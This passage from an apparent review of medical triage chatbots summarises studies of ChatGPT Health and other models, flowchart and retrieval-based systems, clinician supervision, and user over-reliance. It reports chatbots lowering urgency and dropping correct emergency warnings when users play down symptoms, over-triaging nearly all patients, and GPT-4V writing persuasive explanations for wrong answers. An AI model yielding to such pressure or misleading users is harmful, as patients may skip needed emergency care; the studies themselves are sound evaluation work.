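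ChatGPT Health answered 16 versions of each vignette, for a total of 960 answers. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, whether they mentioned an obstacle to care, such as lack of insurance, and whether they included a comment that made the symptoms sound more or less serious. Under the prompt's instructions, the chatbot had to use only the information in that message and choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first.

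These are the results for the vignettes with a single right answer:

| Right level of care | Vignettes | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | – | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 6.2% | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 1.2% | 76.9% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 51.6% | 48.4% | – |

Most of the over-triage in the top row was mild. ChatGPT Health usually suggested a scheduled appointment and sent none of these patients to the emergency department. Over-triage fell from 95% without test results and examination findings to 34% with them. People at home usually have only their symptoms to report, so the 95% figure is closer to their situation.

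The chatbot also had to state how confident it was, but these ratings were useless for spotting errors. Its confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, according to the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for some vignettes being easier than others.

### Four vignettes and two illnesses

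The emergency figure covers only two scenarios, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, in two versions each. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 answers, 28 of them about asthma. It told the patient with ketoacidosis to go to the emergency department in 27 of 32 answers, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it "didn't tell patients" with that condition to go to the hospital.

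The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide had started to build up in the patient's blood, an early sign that breathing is failing. ChatGPT Health included this sign in its explanations, then described the patient as "still speaking in full sentences" and recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

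When a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Combining these with the original 64 answers would cut the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends mostly on which emergencies the researchers chose. The results fit the researchers' view that the chatbot recognises dramatic emergencies but does worse with gradual decline. However, the evidence about gradual decline comes almost entirely from one asthma patient.

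ChatGPT Health is also supposed to show a banner linking to a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 such vignettes. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

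### A replication with other answer formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran the same 60 vignettes on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used only the basic version of each vignette, without comments or obstacles to care. They compared the original prompt with three alternatives. Two of these used messages rewritten the way a patient would write them, with every fact kept.

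| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format had little effect on the overall score but a large effect on the four emergencies. The models' under-triage rate was close to the 52% reported for ChatGPT Health when they answered patient-style messages in free text, and less than half that when they had to reply to the same messages with a letter.

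None of the free-text answers told an emergency patient to stay at home. For the diabetic patient who reported only symptoms, they typically said this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted all the free-text answers into the original scale's four levels. The scale has no level for same-day care, so they had to choose between the emergency department now and a doctor within 24–48 hours. They put every answer they scored as under-triage in the 24–48 hour level.

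Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers advised more urgent care depending on something the user would have to check, watch for or report, and 37% included at least one direct question to the user. In a real conversation the user could reply and the advice could change, but both studies ended after the first answer.

Requiring a model to answer by choosing a letter can also make it look worse. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma vignette, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

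### What the replication does and does not rebut

The replication is a good reason not to quote 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health misses fewer, though, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test it in Australia, where it was not available. They point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in the basic variations, but that result makes it look better than it was. It sent the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department in only one of 16 variations, which happened to be the basic one.

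Doctors also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the patient to the emergency room (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). The doctor who audited answers for the replication thought a less urgent level was appropriate for the version without test results. If that doctor is right, 15 of the 33 errors should not have been counted.

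Free-text advice with conditions may be medically sound and still fail a user, who has to read as far as the condition, take the measurement and act on the result. The language models that scored the answers were instructed to ignore such advice, but a frightened or hurried person may overlook it too. The Oxford participants often failed to pick out a correct medical condition that the chatbot had mentioned.

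Fraile Navarro and colleagues have narrowed their claims. In the title of an earlier version, they blamed the format and "not model capability", but they changed this to "not only" in the current title. The free-text and letter answers were separate responses, so the researchers can't say how much the format changed the advice and how much it changed only the score.

OpenAI made a similar objection before the replication's current version appeared. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real use. The company told Medical Economics that it had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the product before a wider release. The objection is fair, but chatbots often don't ask follow-up questions. In the replication, nearly two-thirds of free-text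 answers contained no direct question, and in CARE-Bench, models often recommended an appointment before they had the facts to choose one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the replication, but they answered the same criticism during peer review. They defended single-letter answers as a way to get reproducible scores, but acknowledged that the format could suppress the hedged advice a chatbot would normally give. They also argued that real users would get worse results, because the vignettes were complete and clearly organised. That is plausible for users who leave out symptoms, but less so if the chatbot asks about them.

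### When somebody plays the symptoms down

The test's most important result for false reassurance is that, in edge cases, ChatGPT Health was more likely to depart from its usual answer when the prompt included a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." Half of the variations included a comment. The advice differed in 32 of 240 edge-case responses with a comment (13.3%) and in 8 of 240 without one (3.3%).

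Ramaswamy and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 36.6. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event under two conditions. The raw counts give a ratio of about 4.5, but the published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same vignette. The share of changed answers rose fourfold, not twelvefold, and about 87% of answers stayed the same.

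The paper's abstract links the effect to family or friends who minimised the symptoms, but some of the comments were false alarms, and the paper reports both kinds of comment together. The abstract also says that most shifts were towards less urgent care. This was true of 21 of the 40 shifts, and eight of the 40 happened without any comment. Of the 32 shifted answers with a comment, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted.

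Comments also had no clear effect on urgent cases with a single right answer. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13.4% of those with a comment and 17.9% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. A friend's opinion therefore seems able to change a borderline decision, but the test doesn't show that it often leads the chatbot to reassure someone who needs an examination.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues left comments out of the main experiment in their replication. In a smaller check, they gave two models all 16 variations of the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus recommended it in 7 of the 16 asthma variations and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variations. Its recommendations were especially inconsistent when the message included a comment.

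Chatbots can also lower their assessment of urgency when a user plays down a symptom later in the conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested this with simulated users and triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model. The chatbots at first correctly identified emergencies such as vaginal bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the simulated user then made light of the symptoms without adding any medical facts, the chatbots lowered the urgency in the next turn and closed the conversation without further action.

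This failure is more worrying than the one in the ChatGPT Health test because the chatbots abandoned a correct emergency warning, but it seems fixable. In a version for Kenya, the chatbot initially kept its warning in only two of nine scenarios in which the user played down symptoms. After the developers revised it, the versions based on ChatGPT and MedGemma kept the warning in every such scenario. Instructing the model to keep its warning was not enough, and the developers also had to change the message-routing software. The improvement might not carry over to real users, who can play down symptoms in ways the scenarios don't cover.

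Other tests now include this kind of pressure. In one case from *MedPRESS* (2026), a patient with a possible warning sign of stroke proposes waiting for a routine appointment if they feel mostly normal again. When the chatbot objects, the patient argues that the same thing happened before and turned out fine. The chatbot should still advise emergency care, because stroke symptoms need it even if they improve. A chatbot should change its advice when a user reports a new fact, such as a normal test result, but not just because the user hopes nothing is wrong.

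### How models compare with symptom checkers and lay people

Without a chatbot, people would still have to decide whether to see a doctor, either alone or with another tool. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of such decisions. Individual symptom checkers chose the right level of care in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, language models in 57.8% to 76.0%, and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%.

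Only five of the studies tested language models, all from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations. The wide range for symptom checkers partly reflects differences between studies. For example, the app Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. Most of the studies used invented, clear-cut cases, and 17 of the 19 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect. Kopka and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify recommending these tools to everyone or advising everyone against them.

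The averages also hide a large difference between levels of urgency:

| Right level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Urgent care | 53.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-urgent appointment | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The models were no better than lay people at recognising emergencies. They scored well on non-urgent appointments largely because they recommended a doctor in nearly every case, including most of those that needed only self-care. (Some cells rest on very little evidence. The models' figure for urgent care comes from a single study.)

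Newer models still tend to overstate urgency. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested ten ChatGPT models, up to GPT-5.2, on 45 symptom descriptions that people had posted on a website where doctors answer questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models recommended the right level of care 63.3% of the time overall, but only 13.4% of the time when self-care was enough. Thirty of the 45 cases called for a non-urgent appointment, so recommending one every time would have been more accurate, at 66.7%.

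Kopka and Feufel then told the models to compare each case with typical ones and to imagine carrying out their decision before settling on it. This raised accuracy on self-care cases to 29.8% without reducing accuracy on the others. The set had only two emergencies, too few to show whether a chatbot that recommends self-care more often would also miss more emergencies.

### Newer tests of emergencies

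*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered 150 patient-style questions about breathing problems in July 2026. Doctors rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Fifty of the questions described emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8% of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

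This test avoids several weaknesses of the earlier ones. It had 50 emergency questions instead of four, the chatbots answered in free text, and the scale included same-day care. When a reply contained several conditional recommendations, the doctors scored the one that matched the symptoms in the question. The results suggest that current chatbots under-triage well under half of emergencies, but still too many to ignore, since even the best of the three missed four of the 50. Like the earlier tests, this one stopped after one reply, so it couldn't measure whether a chatbot's follow-up questions would have improved its advice.

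Chatbots can also give inconsistent answers to the same question. Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, in separate conversations about ten days apart. For ChatGPT-5.5, 6% of the pairs of answers differed enough to change what a patient might do, compared with about 15% for Grok 4.1. Greater consistency doesn't guarantee safety. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) used settings that made a model's answers to Japanese vignettes more repeatable, but the model still under-triaged urgent cases.

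### Symptoms that can wait days but not months

Far fewer tests cover red-flag symptoms that develop slowly than cover emergencies. Someone with occasional rectal bleeding rarely needs an ambulance, but a chatbot could endanger them by advising them to keep an eye on it at home. A test that covers only emergencies can't detect that error. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists four scenarios of this type, each with 32 answers.

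| Symptom | Level the doctors chose | ChatGPT Health's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Growing mole | Within weeks | Correct in 31, too urgent in 1 |
| Low back pain with general signs of illness | Within 24–48 hours | Correct in 31, not urgent enough in 1 |
| Painless, visible blood in the urine | Within weeks or 24–48 hours | Not urgent enough in 1 at most |
| Bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult | Monitor at home | Too urgent in 31 |

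ChatGPT Health almost never told these patients to stay at home, which is encouraging for people with warning signs that develop slowly. It would probably have told the office worker with bloating and bleeding to see a doctor, as long as the message mentioned the bleeding. But the vignettes included all the facts the doctors considered relevant, and four scenarios are too few to establish a rate.

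The answer key for rectal bleeding is debatable. In the British GP records described earlier, the combined risk of cancer and inflammatory bowel disease after rectal bleeding was above 3% at every age. A chatbot that sends a young adult with bleeding to a doctor may therefore be giving better advice than the home care listed in the key. Without this scenario, the over-triage rate for home-care cases would fall from 65% to 54%.

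However, ChatGPT Health's caution makes its advice less useful. When the vignettes gave only symptoms and history, it recommended seeing a doctor for 95% of the patients who could have stayed at home and about 96% of those who needed care. This advice therefore barely separated the two groups, with a likelihood ratio of about 1. With test results and examination findings, the figures were 34% and at least 98%. Only four scenarios represent the patients who could have stayed at home, but Kopka and Feufel found the same tendency in a larger set of real descriptions. A user who has already been advised to see a doctor for a sore throat and for harmless palpitations has little reason to take the same advice more seriously for bleeding.

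## Limiting answers to checked sources and fixed protocols

ChatGPT Health assessed urgency on its own, but developers can restrict a chatbot to answering from documents that doctors have approved, make it follow a clinical flowchart, or have a clinician monitor its answers.

### Answering from approved documents

*Retrieval-augmented generation* means having a model answer from passages fetched from a chosen set of documents. The developer splits the documents into passages. Software then finds the passages closest in meaning to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. CanAnswer matched questions in much the same way to make its suggestions, and its answers came from material that doctors had checked.

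The method makes answers easier to trace and update. When NICE changes an age limit, the developer can replace the relevant page without retraining the model. But the model still writes the reply, so it can misinterpret a passage, drop an important condition or add information from its training data.

A chatbot can also quote an accurate passage that doesn't apply to the person asking. NICE's rule for rectal bleeding, for example, changes at age 50. If the office worker mentions the bleeding but not their age, the chatbot could fetch the rule for younger people and tell the worker, with a correct citation, that bleeding alone doesn't call for a test. Limiting a chatbot to approved documents also doesn't ensure that it will ask about blood if the worker mentions only diet and bloating.

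Some evidence suggests that chatbots can use clinical documents well. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) had AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, base its reasoning on authoritative clinical knowledge. They report that its plans for managing illness over several visits were no worse than those of primary care doctors. However, the study tested the whole system, and it tested managing a patient's care, not deciding whether a new symptom needs examination.

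### How a flowchart system works

A flowchart fixes both the questions a chatbot asks and the advice it gives. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a prototype chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts adapted from the American Medical Association's 2011 home medical guide. Most steps are yes-or-no questions, and each path ends in advice such as self-care, an appointment or emergency evaluation.

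The chatbot first collects the user's sex, age and main concern. Three *agents*, which are language models with separate instructions, then do the rest:

1. The retrieval agent picks a flowchart. It uses retrieval-augmented generation to find the ten charts whose descriptions best match the user's details, then chooses one. If none fits, the chatbot tells the user to seek medical attention.
2. The decision agent interprets each reply. It records whether the reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the user sounds unsure. The chatbot moves on only after a clear yes or no.
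3. The chat agent writes the message. It puts the chart's next question or advice into friendly language, repeats the question after an off-topic reply, and asks for confirmation after an unsure one.

The chart, rather than the model, determines the urgency. Clinicians can check afterwards which path a conversation took and edit any chart they disagree with.

Copyright prevents Liu and colleagues from publishing the full set of charts. The conversation below shows how the office worker might work through an invented chart based on NICE's rules.

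| Question on the chart | The worker's reply | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Are you bleeding heavily, or do you feel faint? | "No, I feel fine." | Takes this as a no and moves on |
| Have you noticed blood after using the toilet? | "Maybe. It could have been something I ate." | Asks the worker to confirm |
| (The same question) | "Yes, there was some on the paper twice." | Takes this as a yes and moves on |
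| Has a doctor already found the cause? | "No." | Takes this as a no and moves on |
| Are you 50 or over? | "I've just turned 50." | Advises asking a doctor about a stool test |

The worker gets the right advice without having to know that the bleeding matters more than the bloating. The flowchart brings back the required questions of the old symptom checkers.

A fixed protocol works only if the retrieval agent picks a chart that includes a question about blood. One of the association's charts covers stools of unusual colour or consistency, but a worker who asks whether diet causes bloating hasn't mentioned stools. If the chatbot picks a bloating chart without that question, it could follow every step correctly and still give false reassurance.

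### What the flowchart tests measured

Liu and colleagues tested the choice of chart and the interpretation of replies separately. No patients took part. Four language models each wrote 2,000 opening statements and 37,200 replies for the tests.

The right chart was among the three closest matches 95.29% of the time, but a conversation can follow only one chart at a time, and the retrieval agent chose the right one 84.66% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest also showing users the three closest charts. That would let some people correct a mistake, but it would also require lay users to judge which chart fits their symptoms, which is part of what they wanted help with.

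The decision agent handled 99.10% of replies acceptably, including those where it leaned towards the wrong answer but stopped to check. It flagged uncertainty in about three-quarters of cases where the reply was hedged, such as "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible". That is cautious, though real users may tire of confirming their answers. It did worst with short replies, mishandling 1.9% of them, including an "Uh-huh".

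Small error rates add up over a conversation. If a chart takes six questions and errors are independent, the chance of at least one mishandled reply is about 5%. With the 15% chance of the wrong chart included, about one conversation in five would contain an error. Not every error would change the advice, since two charts may lead to the same recommendation.

TriageMD could easily do worse in real conversations. The models wrote each opening statement from the name and description of the chart it was meant to match, which probably made the right chart easier to find. They wrote each reply to a single question, with the kind of answer specified in advance. The researchers never ran complete conversations with patients, so the 99.10% figure doesn't show how often TriageMD's final advice was right. They call the system a proof of concept and acknowledge that it can't detect or recover from a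 wrong choice of chart.

In 31% to 46% of the errors, depending on which model wrote the statements, the agent chose the wrong chart because it gave more weight to the patient's age or sex than to the symptom. For example, when a parent wrote about a five-year-old's painful shoulder, the agent chose the chart for limping in children. When a 12-year-old girl described a strange feeling in her chest that was making her anxious, it chose the anxiety chart.

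Other errors are less worrying. For a man with a growing, irregular mole, the agent chose the chart for raised spots and lumps, which is arguably a better choice than the general skin problems chart in the answer key. For a 75-year-old man who coughed after eating, it returned "no flowchart available" although there was a chart for difficulty swallowing. It would have told him to seek medical attention, which is sensible for a possible red-flag symptom. But a chatbot that gives this advice whenever it finds no matching chart will over-triage people with unusual but minor complaints.

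### Following the protocols that nurses use

Many telephone nurses already work from written protocols. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows 314 of these protocols for adults. Each protocol lists its questions in order of urgency, from those that call for an ambulance down to those that call for home care. The model answers the questions from a nurse's written notes, and the most urgent question answered "yes" determines the recommended level of care.

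On 566 invented cases, the system chose the expected disposition 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the same model without the protocols. The over-triage rate was 2% with the protocols and 44% without them. On a subset of 50 cases, the system scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%.

These results show that the software can follow the protocols faithfully. They are weaker evidence that it would be right about real patients, because the protocols' publisher also wrote the cases and designed each one to test one question in one protocol. The unaided model had to match the protocols' detailed categories without seeing the questions that defined them.

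The software also treats anything the notes don't mention as absent. That is reasonable if a nurse has already asked about danger signs. But in a chat with a patient, the software would assume the office worker had no bleeding because the messages didn't mention any. TriageMD avoids this particular error by asking the user each question.

### Having a doctor watch

The Google study of 98 clinic patients used much closer supervision than any consumer chatbot has. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it worked in an early version of the *Lancet* paper. Each patient talked to AMIE on a computer and shared the screen over a video call with one of seven supervising doctors, who stayed out of sight. The doctors had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

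- They saw an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or others.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
- They saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the doctor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The doctors stopped none of the 100 completed conversations. The researchers left two of these out of the analysis because the patients missed their appointments. With a sample this small, the true rate of necessary stops could still be as high as about 3%.

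According to the early version of the paper, supervisors added or corrected something three times. One doctor asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Hits Radio reports higher figures from the final paper, with one invented statement and five conversations in which clinical information was added. Even by the lower count, "no safety stops" doesn't mean that the conversations needed no help. Two of the three interventions concerned emergencies, and a patient alone at home would have had nobody to step in.

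The patients were also at lower risk than the general public, because clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Even so, two people had to leave the study during the chat because one wanted to discuss pregnancy and the other mental health, which differed from the reasons recorded for their visits. A system that chose a flowchart from the recorded complaint would probably have started both on the wrong one.

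According to Hits Radio, a doctor later rated one supervised conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and made the patient anxious. Whether AMIE was wrong to mention cancer depends on the symptoms, since a chatbot that never mentions it may leave people with no reason to get examined. The researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

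### Why live supervision doesn't scale

Microsoft gives 50 million health answers a day. Checking each one for a minute would take more than 100,000 doctors working eight-hour shifts. Live supervision also excludes some people. The Google study required a laptop or desktop computer, and some patients needed a lot of help to set up the call.

Brodeur and colleagues describe several cheaper arrangements. A doctor rates every reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the French health insurer Alan, within 15 minutes. That delay is harmless for someone with occasional rectal bleeding but too long for someone with crushing chest pain waiting to hear whether to call an ambulance. The company Hippocratic AI limits its chatbots to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis and has them hand over to nurses. In a simulated test of another version of AMIE, the chatbot only took the history from the patient and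 sent its suggested diagnoses and plan to a doctor.

Supervising a chatbot takes less work if the patient is about to see a doctor anyway. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review, describes a randomised Chinese trial of 2,138 people. A chatbot called PreA questioned patients for about three and a half minutes and sent a report to the specialist. Consultations then averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes without PreA, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. But this arrangement can't help people decide whether to make an appointment.

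A doctor also has to read the conversation and spot any errors. In the Google study, the doctors who saw the patients said in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, a doctor's newsletter, Ashoo (2026) cites a growing body of research in which doctors often missed errors in medical information written by AI. Approval by a clinician is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, especially if the clinician must review hundreds of mostly good answers.

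Much less is known about unsupervised use. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports a literature search up to August 2026, in which reviews consistently called the lack of assessment after release a critical gap. The closest real-world evaluations it found were of medical chatbots for patients that were supervised by doctors.

### Device rules and how companies describe their products

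Medical-device law could require companies to test a symptom chatbot before selling it. In the US, the UK and the EU, whether the law covers software depends largely on its intended purpose, which regulators judge partly from how the company describes the product.

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals from medical device rules, but not software for patients. The Food and Drug Administration has nevertheless had a policy of not enforcing the rules for some low-risk symptom checklists that suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. It wrote that policy for simpler tools than chatbots that can discuss anything. Under the EU's 2017 regulation, most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment must be assessed by an outside body. Britain's 2002 regulations let the makers of many symptom checkers certify their own products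 as low-risk, and the regulator has since set out plans for stricter classification.

Because intended purpose matters so much, companies have a reason to say that a chatbot provides information or support and to avoid the word "diagnosis". When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such wording, like the warnings chatbots add to their answers, may affect a product's legal status more than how people use it. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor about bleeding will probably treat the answer as medical advice, whatever the company calls it.

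The health technology company Verily has published a formal pre-release test of its chatbot. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) set error limits in advance, then ran a fixed version of the chatbot on 772 synthetic cases. The chatbot questioned a simulated patient in each case, and a panel of doctors who hadn't seen its advice decided the right level of care.

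| Type of error | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases under-triaged | Below 5% | 6.9% |
| Non-urgent cases told to manage at home | Below 15% | 18.4% |
| Non-urgent or self-care cases over-triaged | Below 30% | 11.0% |

The chatbot met only the limit on over-triage. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that it needs further refinement and a study with real users before wider use. Its error rate was highest for people who need an appointment but not urgent care, such as the office worker.

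## Why users believe false reassurance, and what they do next

Bad advice harms a user only if they act on it. The office worker could read that diet explains the bloating and still ask a doctor about the blood. Experiments on trust and surveys of chatbot users give some idea how often people rely on the chatbot instead, but most of this evidence is about what people say they did or would do.

### Measuring over-reliance

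The over-reliance rate is the share of cases in which the user switched to the chatbot's wrong advice, out of all cases where the user was right at first and the chatbot was wrong. Counting how often users agree with a chatbot doesn't measure over-reliance, because agreeing with good advice is sensible. Counting wrong final answers doesn't measure it either, because some users would have been wrong without help.

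Suppose 100 people plan to see a doctor about rectal bleeding, and a chatbot wrongly tells them all that they don't need to. If 30 drop their plans, the over-reliance rate is 30%. *Under-reliance* is the share of cases in which a user who was wrong at first doesn't follow correct advice, for example by continuing to ignore bleeding after a chatbot tells them to get tested.

Researchers can calculate these rates only if they record what people thought before they saw the advice. The Oxford trial didn't do this, though the unpublished Chinese trial did. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for 46 doctors working in dermatology. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a retrieval-augmented chatbot, and could change their own answers.

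| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 48 | Gave up the right answer in 17 (35.4%) |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | Failed to adopt the right answer in 61 (35.7%) |

The doctors' overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. An average gain can therefore hide a substantial rate of over-reliance.

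Citations seem to have made wrong answers more convincing. Doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. A lay user would probably find it even harder than a doctor to notice that a genuine, correctly quoted guideline applies to people of a different age.

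### Whether lay people notice weak answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested how lay people judge written medical answers. These details come from an earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

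About 300 people then took part in three experiments, each reading ten questions with one answer apiece. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than tossing a coin. In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them:

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
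|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

In this table, no difference between the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers was statistically significant. In the third experiment, the researchers told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. These labels mostly made little difference, although people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

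The study is weaker evidence of gullibility than its title suggests. An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if no doctor called it wrong, since three ratings of "maybe" and one of "accurate" were enough. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other doctors, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and doctors' answers from HealthTap. If the weaker AI answers were not much worse than the doctors' answers, participants had less reason to rate them lower.

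HealthTap's answers were also a weak standard of comparison, because they were often hurried and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. The study still shows that people can't reliably tell who wrote a short medical answer, and that they rate answers fairly highly even when doctors have doubts about them.

### When an explanation helps and when it misleads

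A study led by researchers at Columbia University gives better evidence about over-reliance, because they knew which advice was right. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 623 lay people photographs of skin and asked whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

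Each person judged 12 photographs, both with and without advice from an image-recognition program. The researchers chose the photographs so that the program was right about 10 of them. They randomly assigned people to see its answer in one of four forms: alone, with a heatmap of the areas that influenced it, with similar pictures, or with a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V wrote its explanations to support the program's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

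Advice raised people's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect depended heavily on whether the advice was right:

| Form of advice | Change when right | Change when wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| With heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | 62% |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | 61% |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | 61% |

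The last column is calculated from the other two and does not appear in the paper. If the program is right a fraction *p* of the time, advice with a written explanation changes a person's average accuracy by 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) points. This is zero when *p* is 21.1 ÷ 34.5, or about 61%. Below that level, people would do better without advice. At 83%, the program's accuracy in the experiment, the formula gives a gain of about 7.7 points, which matches the published result.

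The break-even point is nearly the same for every form of advice. Written explanations increased the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice by similar proportions. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding an explanation gained 4.8 points when the program was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. Explanations were therefore worth adding if the program was right more than about 58% of the time. These estimates assume people would trust a less accurate program just as much, and the extra loss from explanations was only just statistically significant.

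The formula also counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half the photographs showed harmless moles and overall accuracy rose by 6.1 points, accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point. The advice mostly reduced false alarms and did little to help people find melanomas.

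Xu and colleagues don't report an over-reliance rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If people were initially right about 70% of the photographs that the program got wrong, a fall of 21 points means they lost about 30% of their right answers. The true figure could be quite different, because photographs that a program gets wrong may also be harder for people.

### Who is most easily misled

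The Columbia researchers also tested 153 primary care doctors and found that wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. But comparing them with lay people is unfair, because the doctors had the much harder task of naming a disease from a photograph. Without advice, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy couldn't have fallen by 21 points.

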